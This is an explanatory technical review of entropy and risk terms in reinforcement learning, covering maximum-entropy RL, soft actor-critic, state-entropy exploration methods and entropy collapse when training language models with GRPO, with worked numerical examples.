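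In a diabetes simulator, the risk-averse agent kept an adult patient's blood glucose stable, while a standard risk-neutral algorithm let it fall to a fatal level. In the portfolio experiment, the risk-averse agent with β = 0.01 gained 22% over 2021–2023, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.06, while the risk-neutral version lost 90%. A rival method based on CVaR did better than both, gaining 47% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.66. Some of the figures conflict. At β = 0.1, the portfolio reportedly gained 46% with a Sharpe ratio of −0.86, but a portfolio that gains over the whole period must have a positive average return, so its Sharpe ratio must also be positive if the safe interest rate is taken as zero.

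## Maximising the entropy of the agent's actions

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for choosing actions unpredictably. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used one when searching for the point that maximises a function. On each trial, the learner guessed a point and received the function's value there as its reward. One of their learners maximised the entropy of its guesses as well as the reward, and it did especially well on problems with a hierarchical structure.

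In that task nothing follows a guess. In an MDP, an action also affects which states the agent reaches, and so how much entropy it can collect later. There are therefore two ways to apply the bonus. With a *policy-step bonus*, the agent adds entropy only when it adjusts its action probabilities in the current state, and its value estimates still measure reward alone. With *entropy in the value*, the agent treats entropy like a reward, so future entropy counts as well. It then maximises

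E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)))]

The maximum-entropy objective came into reinforcement learning partly through attempts to model people. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues wanted to infer drivers' preferences from the routes they took. Drivers are inconsistent, so usually no optimal policy reproduces their average behaviour, but many random policies do. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of these because it assumes the least beyond the data.

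*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extends the idea to environments with random transitions. It measures the entropy of each action given only the past, because an agent cannot base an action on states it has not yet seen. The paper proves that the resulting policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss in predicting the person's actions. It also derives the recursion that later learning algorithms use.

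### The soft Bellman equation

Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s, including future entropy but not the entropy of the current choice:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

In state s, the agent needs the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise the average of Q plus α times the entropy. The answer is the softmax policy

π\*(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σₐ e^(Q(s,a)/α)

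To see why, take logarithms, which gives Q(s,a) = α ln π\*(a|s) + α ln Z(s). Substituting this into the score of any other policy π gives

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + α H(π) = α ln Z(s) − α KL(π‖π\*)

The KL divergence is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so the softmax policy is the best one and its score is

V(s) = α ln Σₐ e^(Q(s,a)/α)

This is the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary equation with a log-sum-exp, which approaches the maximum as α goes to zero. With discounting, repeated updates converge to a single solution, as they do for the ordinary equation. Under the softmax policy, an action whose value is α lower than another's is about 2.7 times less likely to be chosen.

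### One payment or four options

Suppose the agent chooses between two branches. The first gives a reward of 1 and then leads to a state with only one action. The second gives a reward of 0 and then leads to a state with four actions, all of which also give 0. Without discounting, the first branch is worth 1 at any temperature α, because a forced choice has no entropy. The second is worth α ln 4.

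| Temperature α | Value of the first branch | Value of the second branch | Probability of choosing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 35% |
| 0.72 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.39 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 6.93 | 77% |

At temperature α = 1, the agent usually takes the second branch, giving up the only reward in the task to have more options afterwards. Below α = 1/ln 4, or about 0.72, it usually takes the reward instead. At very high temperatures, the probability of the second branch approaches 80%, because the agent chooses almost evenly among the five complete paths, and four of them go through that branch.

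An agent with only a policy-step bonus estimates the values of the two branches as 1 and 0, so at temperature 1 it chooses the second branch 27% of the time. It still picks evenly among the four actions there, but their entropy does not add to its value estimate for the branch. Its expected reward is 0.73, compared with 0.40 for the maximum-entropy agent.

Many policy gradient methods use entropy in this more limited way, including an actor-critic method from Mnih and colleagues (2016). Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, warn that the approximations in that method can break the structure of the optimisation problem, so the method may converge to a bad local optimum or not converge at all.

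### Risk-seeking about its own choices

The log-sum-exp is closely related to exponential utility. If a state has n actions, we can split the soft value into two parts:

V(s) = α ln n + α ln[(1/n) Σₐ e^(Q(s,a)/α)]

The second part is the certainty equivalent of Q for an action drawn uniformly at random, with β = −1/α. This certainty equivalent is risk-seeking because β is negative. With α = 1 and two actions worth 0 and 2, a uniform draw has mean 1 but certainty equivalent 1.43. Adding ln 2 gives a soft value of 2.13. The certainty equivalent exceeds the mean because the agent can favour the better action instead of drawing uniformly.

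This risk-seeking does not extend to randomness in the environment. The soft Bellman equation takes a plain average over next states, so an action that leads to a fair coin toss for a reward of 0 or 2 has a Q-value of 1. An agent that applied the same exponential to the coin toss would value it at 1.43 and so prefer it to a guaranteed reward of 1.2.

The α ln n term rewards the number of actions regardless of what they do, and it is the second branch's only advantage in the example. It also makes the objective depend on how the designer lists the actions. Listing the same action twice under different names can raise a state's value, although the agent can do nothing new there. Neu and colleagues also study a version that penalises the KL divergence from a reference policy. If the reference is uniform, the α ln n term disappears, and the agent chooses the second branch only 27% of the time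 at temperature 1.

### A single peak

Action entropy is a non-linear function of the visit frequencies, but a convenient one. Write d(s) for the total frequency of state s. The entropy term, averaged over visits, is

H(d) = −Σ d(s,a) ln[d(s,a)/d(s)]

Neu and colleagues proved that this function is concave, which means that along any straight line between two lists of frequencies it lies on or above the chord. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, give a direct proof. If the frequencies move in a direction u(s,a), the second derivative of H is

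−Σₛ [Σₐ u(s,a)²/d(s,a) − (Σₐ u(s,a))²/d(s)]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the bracket is never negative, so H is concave. Expected reward is linear in the frequencies, so adding αH to it gives a concave objective, and every local maximum over the polytope is global. The penalty on per-step variance instead adds a convex term to the objective.

A maximum-entropy agent gains nothing from memory. If an agent varies its action probabilities with the past, a memoryless policy with the same visit frequencies earns the same reward and has at least as much entropy. Unlike a variance penalty, the entropy in each state depends only on the policy there, so the agent can add it to that state's reward and use dynamic programming. Neu and colleagues show that the soft Bellman equation is the dual of the concave problem, just as the ordinary Bellman equation is the dual of the linear program.

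### Soft actor-critic

The soft Bellman equation requires a sum over all actions, which is impractical for a robot that sets several motor torques at once. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, developed a method for such tasks, usually abbreviated to SAC. It approximates a form of policy iteration with two steps:

1. Estimate the soft value of the current policy by moving Q(s,a) towards r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)], where a′ is a fresh action from the policy. The average of −ln π is the entropy.
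2. Move the policy towards the softmax of Q/α by reducing the KL divergence between them.

In a finite problem with exact updates, no round of these steps lowers the soft value of any action, and the policies converge to the optimum. SAC uses neural networks, so this guarantee no longer applies. The policy is usually a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread depend on the state. SAC learns from a buffer of stored transitions. It also trains two estimates of Q and uses the lower one to counteract overestimation.

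In tests on simulated robots, SAC roughly matched other algorithms on the easier tasks and beat them by a wide margin on the harder ones. DDPG, an earlier actor-critic with a deterministic policy, made no progress on a four-legged robot or on two humanoids.

The first version of SAC was sensitive to the reward scale, because multiplying all rewards by 100 has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by 100. If the rewards were too small, the agent acted almost uniformly at random. If they were too large, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck at a poor solution. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed temperature α with a target for the average entropy. The algorithm raises α when the entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above, while allowing more randomness in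 some states than in others.

The best policy under a limit on entropy is also optimal for the weighted version at some temperature, because the objective is concave in the frequencies. This is not guaranteed under a limit on variance.

### Does the bonus improve exploration?

In the earlier two-action example, a greedy agent could permanently abandon the better action after one unlucky try. With α = 0.5, a softmax agent with the same estimates, 1 and 0, still picks the better action 12% of the time, so it soon corrects its mistake. Once it has learned the true averages, 1 and 1.5, it picks the better action 73% of the time and earns an average of 1.37 per step, instead of the 1.5 it would earn by always picking that action. This loss remains as long as α stays at 0.5. Haarnoja and colleagues avoided most of it in their benchmarks by evaluating SAC with the trained policy's mean action instead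 of a sampled one.

A softmax policy makes low-valued actions rarer, whether the agent has tried them once or a thousand times. The entropy bonus therefore prevents the agent from settling too early, but doesn't direct it towards unfamiliar states.

Han and Sung (2021), in *A Max-Min Entropy Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, tested exploration without any reward. The agent started in a corner of a four-room maze, 100 units on each side, and could move up to one unit in each direction per step. The optimal policy under the maximum-entropy objective draws every move uniformly. SAC at first visited more places than this uniform policy, but it stopped finding new ones after about 300,000 steps, and on average over 30 runs it ended up having visited fewer.

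To find the cause, Han and Sung used separate temperatures for the policy step and the value. They kept the policy temperature at 1 and set the value temperature to 0, 0.1 or 1. At 0, the agent ranged about as widely as the uniform policy. As the value temperature rose, its range shrank. They trace this to a feedback loop:

- The agent visits places near the start most often, so they fill the buffer of stored transitions.
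- Their value estimates rise first, because the algorithm updates them most often with the entropy bonus.
- The policy then steers back towards these places, which makes its moves less random and lowers the estimated value of going elsewhere.

This failure comes from learning from samples, since exact policy iteration would find the uniform policy. It still undermines the argument that including entropy in the value helps exploration by drawing the agent to places with more options. Even under the uniform policy, the agent covers the maze inefficiently because it often retraces its steps. Covering the maze evenly requires an objective that includes state entropy.

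### Does it make learning smoother?

Another common explanation for the success of entropy bonuses is that they smooth the optimisation landscape. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) attributes this claim to Ahmed and colleagues (2019). The concavity result supports it in finite problems, but only when the agent optimises the visit frequencies directly. If the agent optimises the weights of a neural network instead, the objective can still have many local optima.

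The experiments with SAC offer some practical support. On a simulated humanoid, five runs of SAC with different random seeds gave similar results, while five runs of a deterministic variant varied widely. The variant had no entropy term in either the policy step or the value. But it also explored with a fixed amount of noise, whereas SAC learns how much to use, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the entropy objective from that of adjustable noise.

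In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) ran many experiments to separate the effects of using entropy in the policy step and in the value. Keeping entropy in the policy step but removing it from the value gave comparable or better performance and robustness. They recommend either removing entropy from the value or shifting the entropy term so that its average is zero.

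They also found that including entropy in the value can make agents too optimistic or too pessimistic in tasks where runs end. For example, with four actions, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, acting at random forever earns a discounted entropy bonus of 13.9, so an agent that could end the run at once for a reward of 10 would do better to keep acting at random. With continuous actions, entropy can also favour ending the run early. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is negative when w < 1, so an agent that has to act precisely can lose value at every step.

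### Robustness

A policy that knows several ways to do a task should cope better when one of them stops working. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turned this intuition into theorems. The simpler one concerns an adversary who changes the rewards after seeing the policy. In a single choice, the adversary lowers the reward of action a by δ(a), or raises it if δ(a) is negative, within the limit

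Σₐ e^δ(a) ≤ e^ε

The exponential heavily penalises large reductions in reward. With α = 1, a policy's worst-case expected reward under the adversary is its original expected reward plus its entropy minus ε. The policy that maximises this worst case is therefore the maximum-entropy policy.

One of Eysenbach and Levine's examples has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. Let the adversary's budget ε be ln 2, the smallest value that allows it to leave the rewards unchanged. If the agent always takes the better action, the adversary can reduce that action's reward to 1.31. The softmax policy takes the better action 73% of the time, and the adversary does the most damage to it by setting both rewards to 1.62. Compared with always taking the better action, the softmax policy's expected reward is 0.27 lower on the original rewards but 0.31 higher in the worst case.

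The theorem for changed transition probabilities has more conditions. The original rewards r must be positive, and the agent must train on a different reward, (ln r)/T plus the entropy of the next state, where T is the length of the run. The agent can ignore the entropy term if every transition is equally noisy, but otherwise it needs a model of the environment. The agent then maximises a lower bound on its worst-case performance, and this bound may be well below the true worst case. Eysenbach and Levine also state that the policy is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. The range of changes the theorem covers grows with the policy's entropy, so a small temperature gives little protection.

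Their experiments are consistent with this. SAC learned to push a puck to a goal along many routes, while a deterministic policy from TD3 used only one. When an obstacle blocked that route, the deterministic policy nearly always hit it, while SAC often went round. When an outside force displaced the puck mid-run, only the agent with the highest temperature could handle large displacements. In another task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole that an adversary moved to the worst nearby position. Both methods succeeded almost every time when the shifts were small. At 1.5 and 2 cm only SAC did, and at larger shifts both failed.

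In a navigation task, adding random noise to a deterministic policy helped it get past a new obstacle but also sent it into penalised areas. The maximum-entropy agent acted precisely near those areas and more randomly elsewhere, so noise alone did not explain the benefit of maximising entropy.

The evidence from physical robots is weaker. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot on flat ground for about two hours. Without further training, it then walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and went down stairs. They credit entropy maximisation for this robustness, but did not compare the robot with one trained without it. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a policy-step bonus may be enough for robustness in practice, although the theorems are about the full objective.

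### When precision matters

Zhang, Chang and Gao describe tasks in which the full objective leads to the wrong behaviour even with perfect optimisation. In their simplest example, every action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, the reward is 1 for an action between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 for any other. In the bad state, the reward is always −1. The best plan is to go to the good state and then choose an action within the narrow range.

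At temperature 1, the soft value of the good state is about 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61, because the agent has to keep its action within an interval of width 0.2. In the bad state, it can use the full width of 2, so the soft value is about −1 + ln 2 = −0.31. With γ = 0.99, the first action is therefore worth −0.603 if it leads to the good state and −0.304 if it leads to the bad one. In the paper's test, SAC learned to go to the bad state almost every time, while PPO, run without an entropy bonus, learned the correct policy.

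The exact maximum-entropy policy would be less extreme. It would still go to the good state 43% of the time, because the two values differ by only 0.3. SAC's Gaussian policy has its single peak over the actions that lead to the bad state. When the temperature α is below about 0.87, the good state has the higher soft value.

Zhang and colleagues generalise the example to any MDP with continuous actions. Between a chosen state and each state that can follow it, they insert a new state where some actions continue as before and the rest end the run. By choosing the widths of the two sets of actions and the final reward, they can give the new state any soft value. A small compensating reward leaves the ordinary optimal policy unchanged. If they do this everywhere, the maximum-entropy policy can become as bad as the worst policy in the original problem.

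The construction depends on continuous actions and on a temperature fixed in advance. With n discrete actions, entropy lies between 0 and ln n, so the maximum-entropy policy loses at most α ln n/(1 − γ) in expected return. For four actions, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.39. This limit doesn't apply to continuous actions, because entropy falls without bound as the policy becomes more precise.

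Their experiments show that the problem also occurs in less artificial tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all in simulation. SAC learned well with a simplified model of the quadrotor but always failed with a realistic one. Tuning the temperature automatically helped in some of these tasks, but SAC still did not outperform PPO. SAC was better in three other tasks. In one of them, the agent had to go round a wall, and PPO got stuck in front of the wall because it stopped exploring too soon.

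SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic, without entropy in its value, on SAC's data. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave its path, this critic gave the highest value to braking and steering back, while the soft critic gave higher values to driving further off. They then modified SAC to use the second critic wherever the two disagreed strongly. The modified agent brought the vehicle back on course and kept the quadrotor near its path. Zhang and colleagues do not propose this as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics across all actions is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

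## Maximising the entropy of the states visited

An agent with maximum action entropy can still cover its environment slowly, as in Han and Sung's maze. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, apply entropy to the states instead. Their agent receives no rewards and looks for the policy whose visits are most even, by maximising

H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) ln d(s)

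where d(s) is the visit frequency of state s, summed over actions. The hope is that an agent that already gets everywhere will learn quickly once it has a task.

### Why random actions are not enough

An agent that acts at random can visit states unevenly, as in an example with ten rooms in a row. "Forward" takes the agent to the next room, or leaves it where it is if it is in the last room. "Back" takes it to the first room. An agent that chooses by coin flip is in the last room only if its last nine moves were all forward. In the long run, it spends half its time in the first room and 0.2% in the last, and its state entropy is 1.38. An agent that repeatedly goes forward nine times and then back spends a tenth of its time in each room, which gives the highest possible state entropy, ln 10, or 2.30.

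Each extra room halves the share of time the random agent spends in the last room. With 30 rooms, it spends about one step in 537 million there. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) likewise notes that Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires visiting every state infinitely often, which even random actions may not achieve in large state spaces.

### Averaging policies and averaging visits

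State entropy is awkward to optimise over action probabilities because it is not a concave function of them. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a triangle of six states, with one in the top row, two in the middle and three at the bottom. The agent starts at the top and takes two steps, each down to the left or down to the right, then stays where it is. With γ close to 1, it spends almost all its discounted time in the bottom row.

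| | Probability of left at the top | Left at the middle-left state | Left at the middle-right state | Shares of the bottom states | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |
| Second policy | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 | 1.082 |

Both policies spread their visits evenly, but the policy halfway between them does not, so its entropy is lower. Entropy is therefore not concave in the action probabilities, since a concave function cannot be lower between two points of equal height. The chance of reaching a bottom state is a sum of products of action probabilities, and averaging two policies' action probabilities does not generally average those products.

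The dip disappears if the agent flips a coin once, at the start, and then follows the first or the second policy for the whole run. This averages the two policies' visit frequencies, so each bottom state has a visit frequency of a third. State entropy is a concave function of the visit frequencies, because d(s) is a sum of the frequencies d(s,a) and −x ln x is concave. Every local maximum over the polytope is therefore global, as with action entropy. The agent also needs no memory, although it may need to randomise.

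Unlike action entropy, state entropy has no Bellman equation, because each visit's contribution depends on how often the agent reaches that state across all trajectories.

### Paying for rare visits

For small changes in the frequencies, however, entropy is almost linear, and a linear objective is an ordinary reward. The slope of H with respect to d(s) is −ln d(s) − 1, which is high for states the agent seldom visits. Used as if it were a reward, such a gradient is a pseudo-reward. The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues starts with any policy and repeats four steps:

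1. Estimate the visit frequencies of the current mixture of policies.
2. Set the pseudo-reward of each state to the slope of the entropy at those frequencies.
3. Find a policy that maximises the expected return for this pseudo-reward.
4. Add it to the mixture with weight η, and scale the weights of the older policies down by 1 − η.

The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each run and follows it throughout, so the mixture's state-visit frequencies are the weighted average of its policies' frequencies. The procedure for building the mixture is known in optimisation as the Frank–Wolfe or conditional gradient method.

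The slope of the entropy is infinite for a state with no visits, so Hazan and colleagues maximise a smoothed entropy, −Σ d(s) ln(d(s) + σ), where σ is a small positive number. Its slope is finite everywhere, and its value differs from the true entropy by at most σ times the number of states.

Suppose that the agent picks one of three rooms in each episode and stays there. It starts with a policy that always picks room A. With σ = 0.01 and equal weights for all policies in the mixture, the algorithm goes as follows:

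| Policies in the mixture | Entropy | Pseudo-reward of A | Of B | Of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.00 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| A, B | 0.69 | −0.31 | −0.31 | 4.61 |
| A, B, C | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After the first round, B and C tie for the highest pseudo-reward, and the agent adds B to the mixture. After the second, C alone has the highest, so it adds C. Once all three rooms have the same pseudo-reward, no policy can do better than the mixture, so the mixture is optimal. The agent still visits only one room per episode, so the visits are even only on average over episodes.

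With equal weights, the second policy enters the mixture with weight 1/2 and the third with weight 1/3. The published algorithm instead gives the new policy the same weight η in every round. With η = 1/3, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.64 and then 1.06, but falls to 1.05 in the next round because a new policy gets too much weight once the mixture is nearly even. A smaller η gets closer to the maximum entropy but takes more rounds.

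### What the theorem guarantees

The proof compares the mixture with the best possible policy. Because the objective is concave, the pseudo-reward never understates how much a move towards that policy would gain. Each round therefore closes a fraction η of the remaining gap, apart from errors. After T rounds the gap is at most

B e^(−ηT) + ηL + 2Lε₀ + ε₁

where B bounds the pseudo-reward and L measures how quickly it changes with the frequencies. The agent's frequency estimates are off by at most ε₀, and its planning falls short of the best return by at most ε₁.

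For a fixed L, the number of rounds does not depend on the size of the MDP. But the smoothed entropy has L = 2/σ, and σ has to shrink as the number of states n grows. To come within ε of the maximum entropy, Hazan and colleagues set σ = ε/(20n) and require

T ≥ (400n/ε²) ln(10 ln n/ε)

For three rooms and ε = 0.1, the theorem's bound is about 564,000 rounds, although adding two policies was enough in the example. The theorem shows that the method cannot get stuck, but the bound is far too loose to predict the running time.

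It also assumes good planning and good estimates. If the agent knows the transition probabilities of a finite MDP, it can compute both. Otherwise, it must be able to restart from the initial state any number of times. It then treats a state as unknown until it has tried every action there often enough, and plans as if unknown states gave the maximum reward. The resulting plan is either nearly optimal or soon leads to an unknown state, which can happen only a limited number of times. The bound on the number of episodes contains a term that grows as n³/ε⁶, so halving the error ε multiplies that term by 64. With neural networks, neither the planning nor the estimates are guaranteed to be good.

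The experiments were a proof of concept. The 2018 version used two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Pendulum, with states divided into grids of 10 × 9 and 8 × 8 cells respectively, and a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The 2019 version replaced MountainCar with a humanoid whose state has 376 dimensions. Planning for Ant and the humanoid used soft actor-critic, with 30 episodes of 5,000 steps per round. Entropy rose from round to round in every task, and the agent learned to reach the accessible states within a few rounds. Over 20 repetitions, Ant also visited more distinct positions in a fixed time as its mixture grew. The only comparison was with random actions, a weak baseline. The experiments also derived the pseudo-reward from a related objective, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the agent's, which favours unvisited states more strongly than entropy does.

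Ant's state has 29 dimensions, which Hazan and colleagues reduced to seven before counting visits. They divided two of the seven into 16 intervals each and the other five into 15 each, which makes about 194 million cells. Each estimate used 100,000 steps, so it left at least 99.9% of the cells empty.

### Distances instead of counts

Later methods often use the distances between visited states instead of cells. For each state in a sample, the agent finds the distance R to its k-th nearest neighbour. R is large in regions the agent rarely visits. If N is the sample size and V the volume of a ball with radius R, the density there is about k/(NV). The average of −ln[k/(NV)], plus a small correction that depends on k, estimates the entropy. Up to constants, each state's pseudo-reward is then ln R. For the points 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, with k = 1, the distances are 1, 1, 1 and 8, so the pseudo-rewards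 are 0, 0, 0 and 2.08.

This requires a sensible measure of distance between states. Two camera images can show the same place even if most of their pixels differ, so methods for such inputs first use a network to convert each state into a short list of numbers. The network is either trained or, as *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) notes, fixed with random weights.

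*SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) points out that popular methods measure distances among all the states in the agent's store of past experience, so they estimate the entropy of the store rather than that of the current policy. In the three-room task, an agent could visit only A, then only B, then only C, for equal lengths of time. Its store would cover the three rooms evenly, but its final policy would visit only C.

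SEMDICE returns to the concave problem over visit frequencies, maximising the state entropy minus a penalty for departing from the frequencies in the stored data, subject to the usual balance conditions. Lee and colleagues attach a multiplier to each condition and solve for the frequencies, which leaves a single convex minimisation over two functions of the state. Its solution gives the ratio of how often each stored action should occur to how often it occurs in the data, and SEMDICE extracts one policy from these ratios. The agent can estimate the terms of the minimisation from stored transitions, whatever policy produced them. The practical version is exact only for deterministic transitions, and it still needs the density of the stored states.

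The first test of SEMDICE used 100 random MDPs with 20 states and four actions. SEMDICE converged to the optimal policy. A method that rewarded states for being rare in the stored data made that data nearly even across states, but its policy did not visit states as evenly. A policy gradient that used only fresh data also got close to the optimum, but it needed about 100 times as many samples. In MountainCar, the policies of earlier entropy methods kept changing throughout training, whereas SEMDICE's coverage grew steadily and settled.

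### Solving for the frequencies directly

*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) introduces EVE, a method that needs no trial runs but requires a known, deterministic environment. EVE maximises the long-run entropy of state-action pairs, which equals the state entropy plus the average action entropy. It may therefore visit states slightly less evenly in exchange for more varied actions.

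The difficulty is circular: the pseudo-reward −ln d(s,a) depends on the frequencies, which depend on the policy, which depends on the pseudo-reward. EVE first adds a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. The optimal frequencies then factor into two eigenvectors of a matrix, one of which describes where a pair leads and the other how the agent gets there. Adamczyk and colleagues eliminate the second and are left with an equation for the first, u. In its simplest form, each update sets

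u(s,a) ← √(F/G)

where F is the average of u over the pairs that can follow (s,a), and G is the sum of 1/u over the pairs that can precede it, weighted by their transition probabilities. A pair scores highly if it leads to other high-scoring pairs, and less highly if the agent would often end up there anyway. Both averages use the reference policy. Repeated updates converge to a single solution, up to scale. The agent then makes the resulting policy its new reference and starts again, so that the KL penalty fades away.

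In a grid world where stepping off a cliff sends the agent back to the start, EVE reached a higher entropy than Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, with fewer updates. Its policy was far from random, because the agent has to avoid the cliff to keep exploring. The test covers one small grid. Learning from samples would require a model of the transitions into each state as well as out of it.

*K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mixture of policies but trains them all at once. Up to 50 policies share most of one neural network and control 1,000 simulated Ants. They maximise a nearest-neighbour estimate of the entropy of their pooled states, so a policy raises it by going where the others do not. In the three-room task, each of three policies could specialise in one room.

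With the same total number of runs, a single policy achieved the highest entropy where the Ants could move freely, since it learned from all the data. On terrain with pyramids or caves, 50 policies achieved higher entropy. They also differed more from one another than 10 policies did. The average KL divergence between the states one policy visited and those the others visited rose from 0.53 to 0.88 on the pyramids, and from 0.88 to 1.04 in the caves.

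### The best start for an unknown task

Lee and colleagues justify visiting states evenly with a worst-case argument from *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021). An agent trains without rewards and reaches state frequencies ρ. An opponent then chooses a reward function, and the agent adapts to new frequencies d. The agent's loss is the reward it still misses plus KL(d‖ρ), which represents the effort of changing. The opponent can make the rewards so large that only complete adaptation is worthwhile. The worst-case loss is therefore the largest KL(d‖ρ) over all feasible d, and the best starting point is the ρ that minimises it.

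In the three-room task, an agent that has to move all its visits to room s incurs a penalty of −ln ρ(s). The penalty is largest when the task is in the room the agent visits least, so visiting all three rooms equally often minimises the worst-case penalty, which is then ln 3, or about 1.10.

This conclusion depends on the agent being able to spend all its time in any one state. Suppose that B and C are behind the same door and that chance decides which of them the agent enters. The agent can still visit all three rooms evenly by choosing A a third of the time, and a task in A still requires an adaptation of 1.10. But it can no longer specialise in B or C, so it needs less preparation for them. If it chooses A half the time, adapting fully to either A or the door requires an adaptation of ln 2, or 0.69. The best starting policy therefore visits A, B and C in shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which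 gives an entropy of 1.04, below the maximum.

Lee and colleagues state the result for the uniform distribution without this condition. Eysenbach and colleagues prove a theorem that covers only feasible frequencies, and in it the best start is instead the average over a set of skills. These skills are policies chosen so that the states visited give as much information as possible about which policy is running. In the example, the two skills are "go to A" and "use the door". Eysenbach and colleagues describe their model of adaptation as idealised, because the agent changes its state frequencies directly and exactly. A real agent has to change the weights of a network and gather data to learn how.

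If the likely tasks are known, a worst-case argument is too cautious. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) considers an agent that must find a goal drawn from a known distribution, and shows that it should visit each state in proportion to the square root of the probability that the goal is there. In the original three-room task, suppose the goal is in A with probability 2/3 and in B or C with probability 1/6 each. The agent takes three episodes on average to find the goal if it divides its visits equally among the rooms or in proportion to these probabilities. The square-root rule gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and reduces the average to 2.67 episodes.

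An agent can also visit states evenly yet learn little about how its environment works. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct an MDP with three states in which one action reveals an unknown fact about the transitions. Every policy that maximises state entropy in the worst case ignores this action, moves to a random state and stays there. Moving at random spreads the visits across states, whereas the revealing action always leads to the same state in a given environment. This result concerns what the finished policy finds out in a run, and an agent may already have learned the fact during training. Adamczyk and colleagues mention a related weakness, the "noisy TV", a source of endless random novelty that attracts an agent but has nothing to teach it.

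Training for state entropy helps in practice. De Paola and colleagues gave their Ants a reward only for reaching a goal. Agents that started from an entropy-maximising policy clearly outperformed those that started from random weights. Agents that started from the best of the 50 policies for each goal learned fastest at first, though those that started from a single policy eventually did about as well.

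Lee and colleagues compared pretraining methods on 12 simulated robot tasks, training for 2 million steps without reward and then 100,000 steps with it. SEMDICE adapted better than earlier state-entropy methods and better than methods that reward prediction errors. It did worse than CIC, which learns a set of distinguishable skills. This fits the theorem of Eysenbach and colleagues, but CIC also learns a compact representation of the states. Lee and colleagues expect that adding such a representation would improve SEMDICE.

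## Risk and entropy terms in training language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it is a policy in a simple MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. To train the model by reinforcement learning, developers give it a prompt, sample several answers and score each one. The score comes from a checker, which might compare the final number with the known solution, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The score usually arrives only at the end of the answer, so it is the whole return. The update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely.

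Much recent work starts from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm described in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Every token in an answer gets the same "advantage", which is the answer's score minus the average score of all answers to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, tokens in the correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all 16 have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

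### Entropy collapse

Xu and colleagues trained an open mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO and tracked its action entropy, averaged over tokens. The entropy started at about 0.25, roughly that of a 93-to-7 split between two tokens. It dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and soon came close to zero, which is called entropy collapse.

A language model computes each token's probability by applying a softmax to numbers called logits. Raising a token's logit lowers the entropy H if the token's log-probability is above the average, −H, and raises the entropy if it is below. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, reinforcing the first lowers the entropy and reinforcing either of the others raises it. The model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so rewarding its samples concentrates the distribution and penalising them spreads it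 out.

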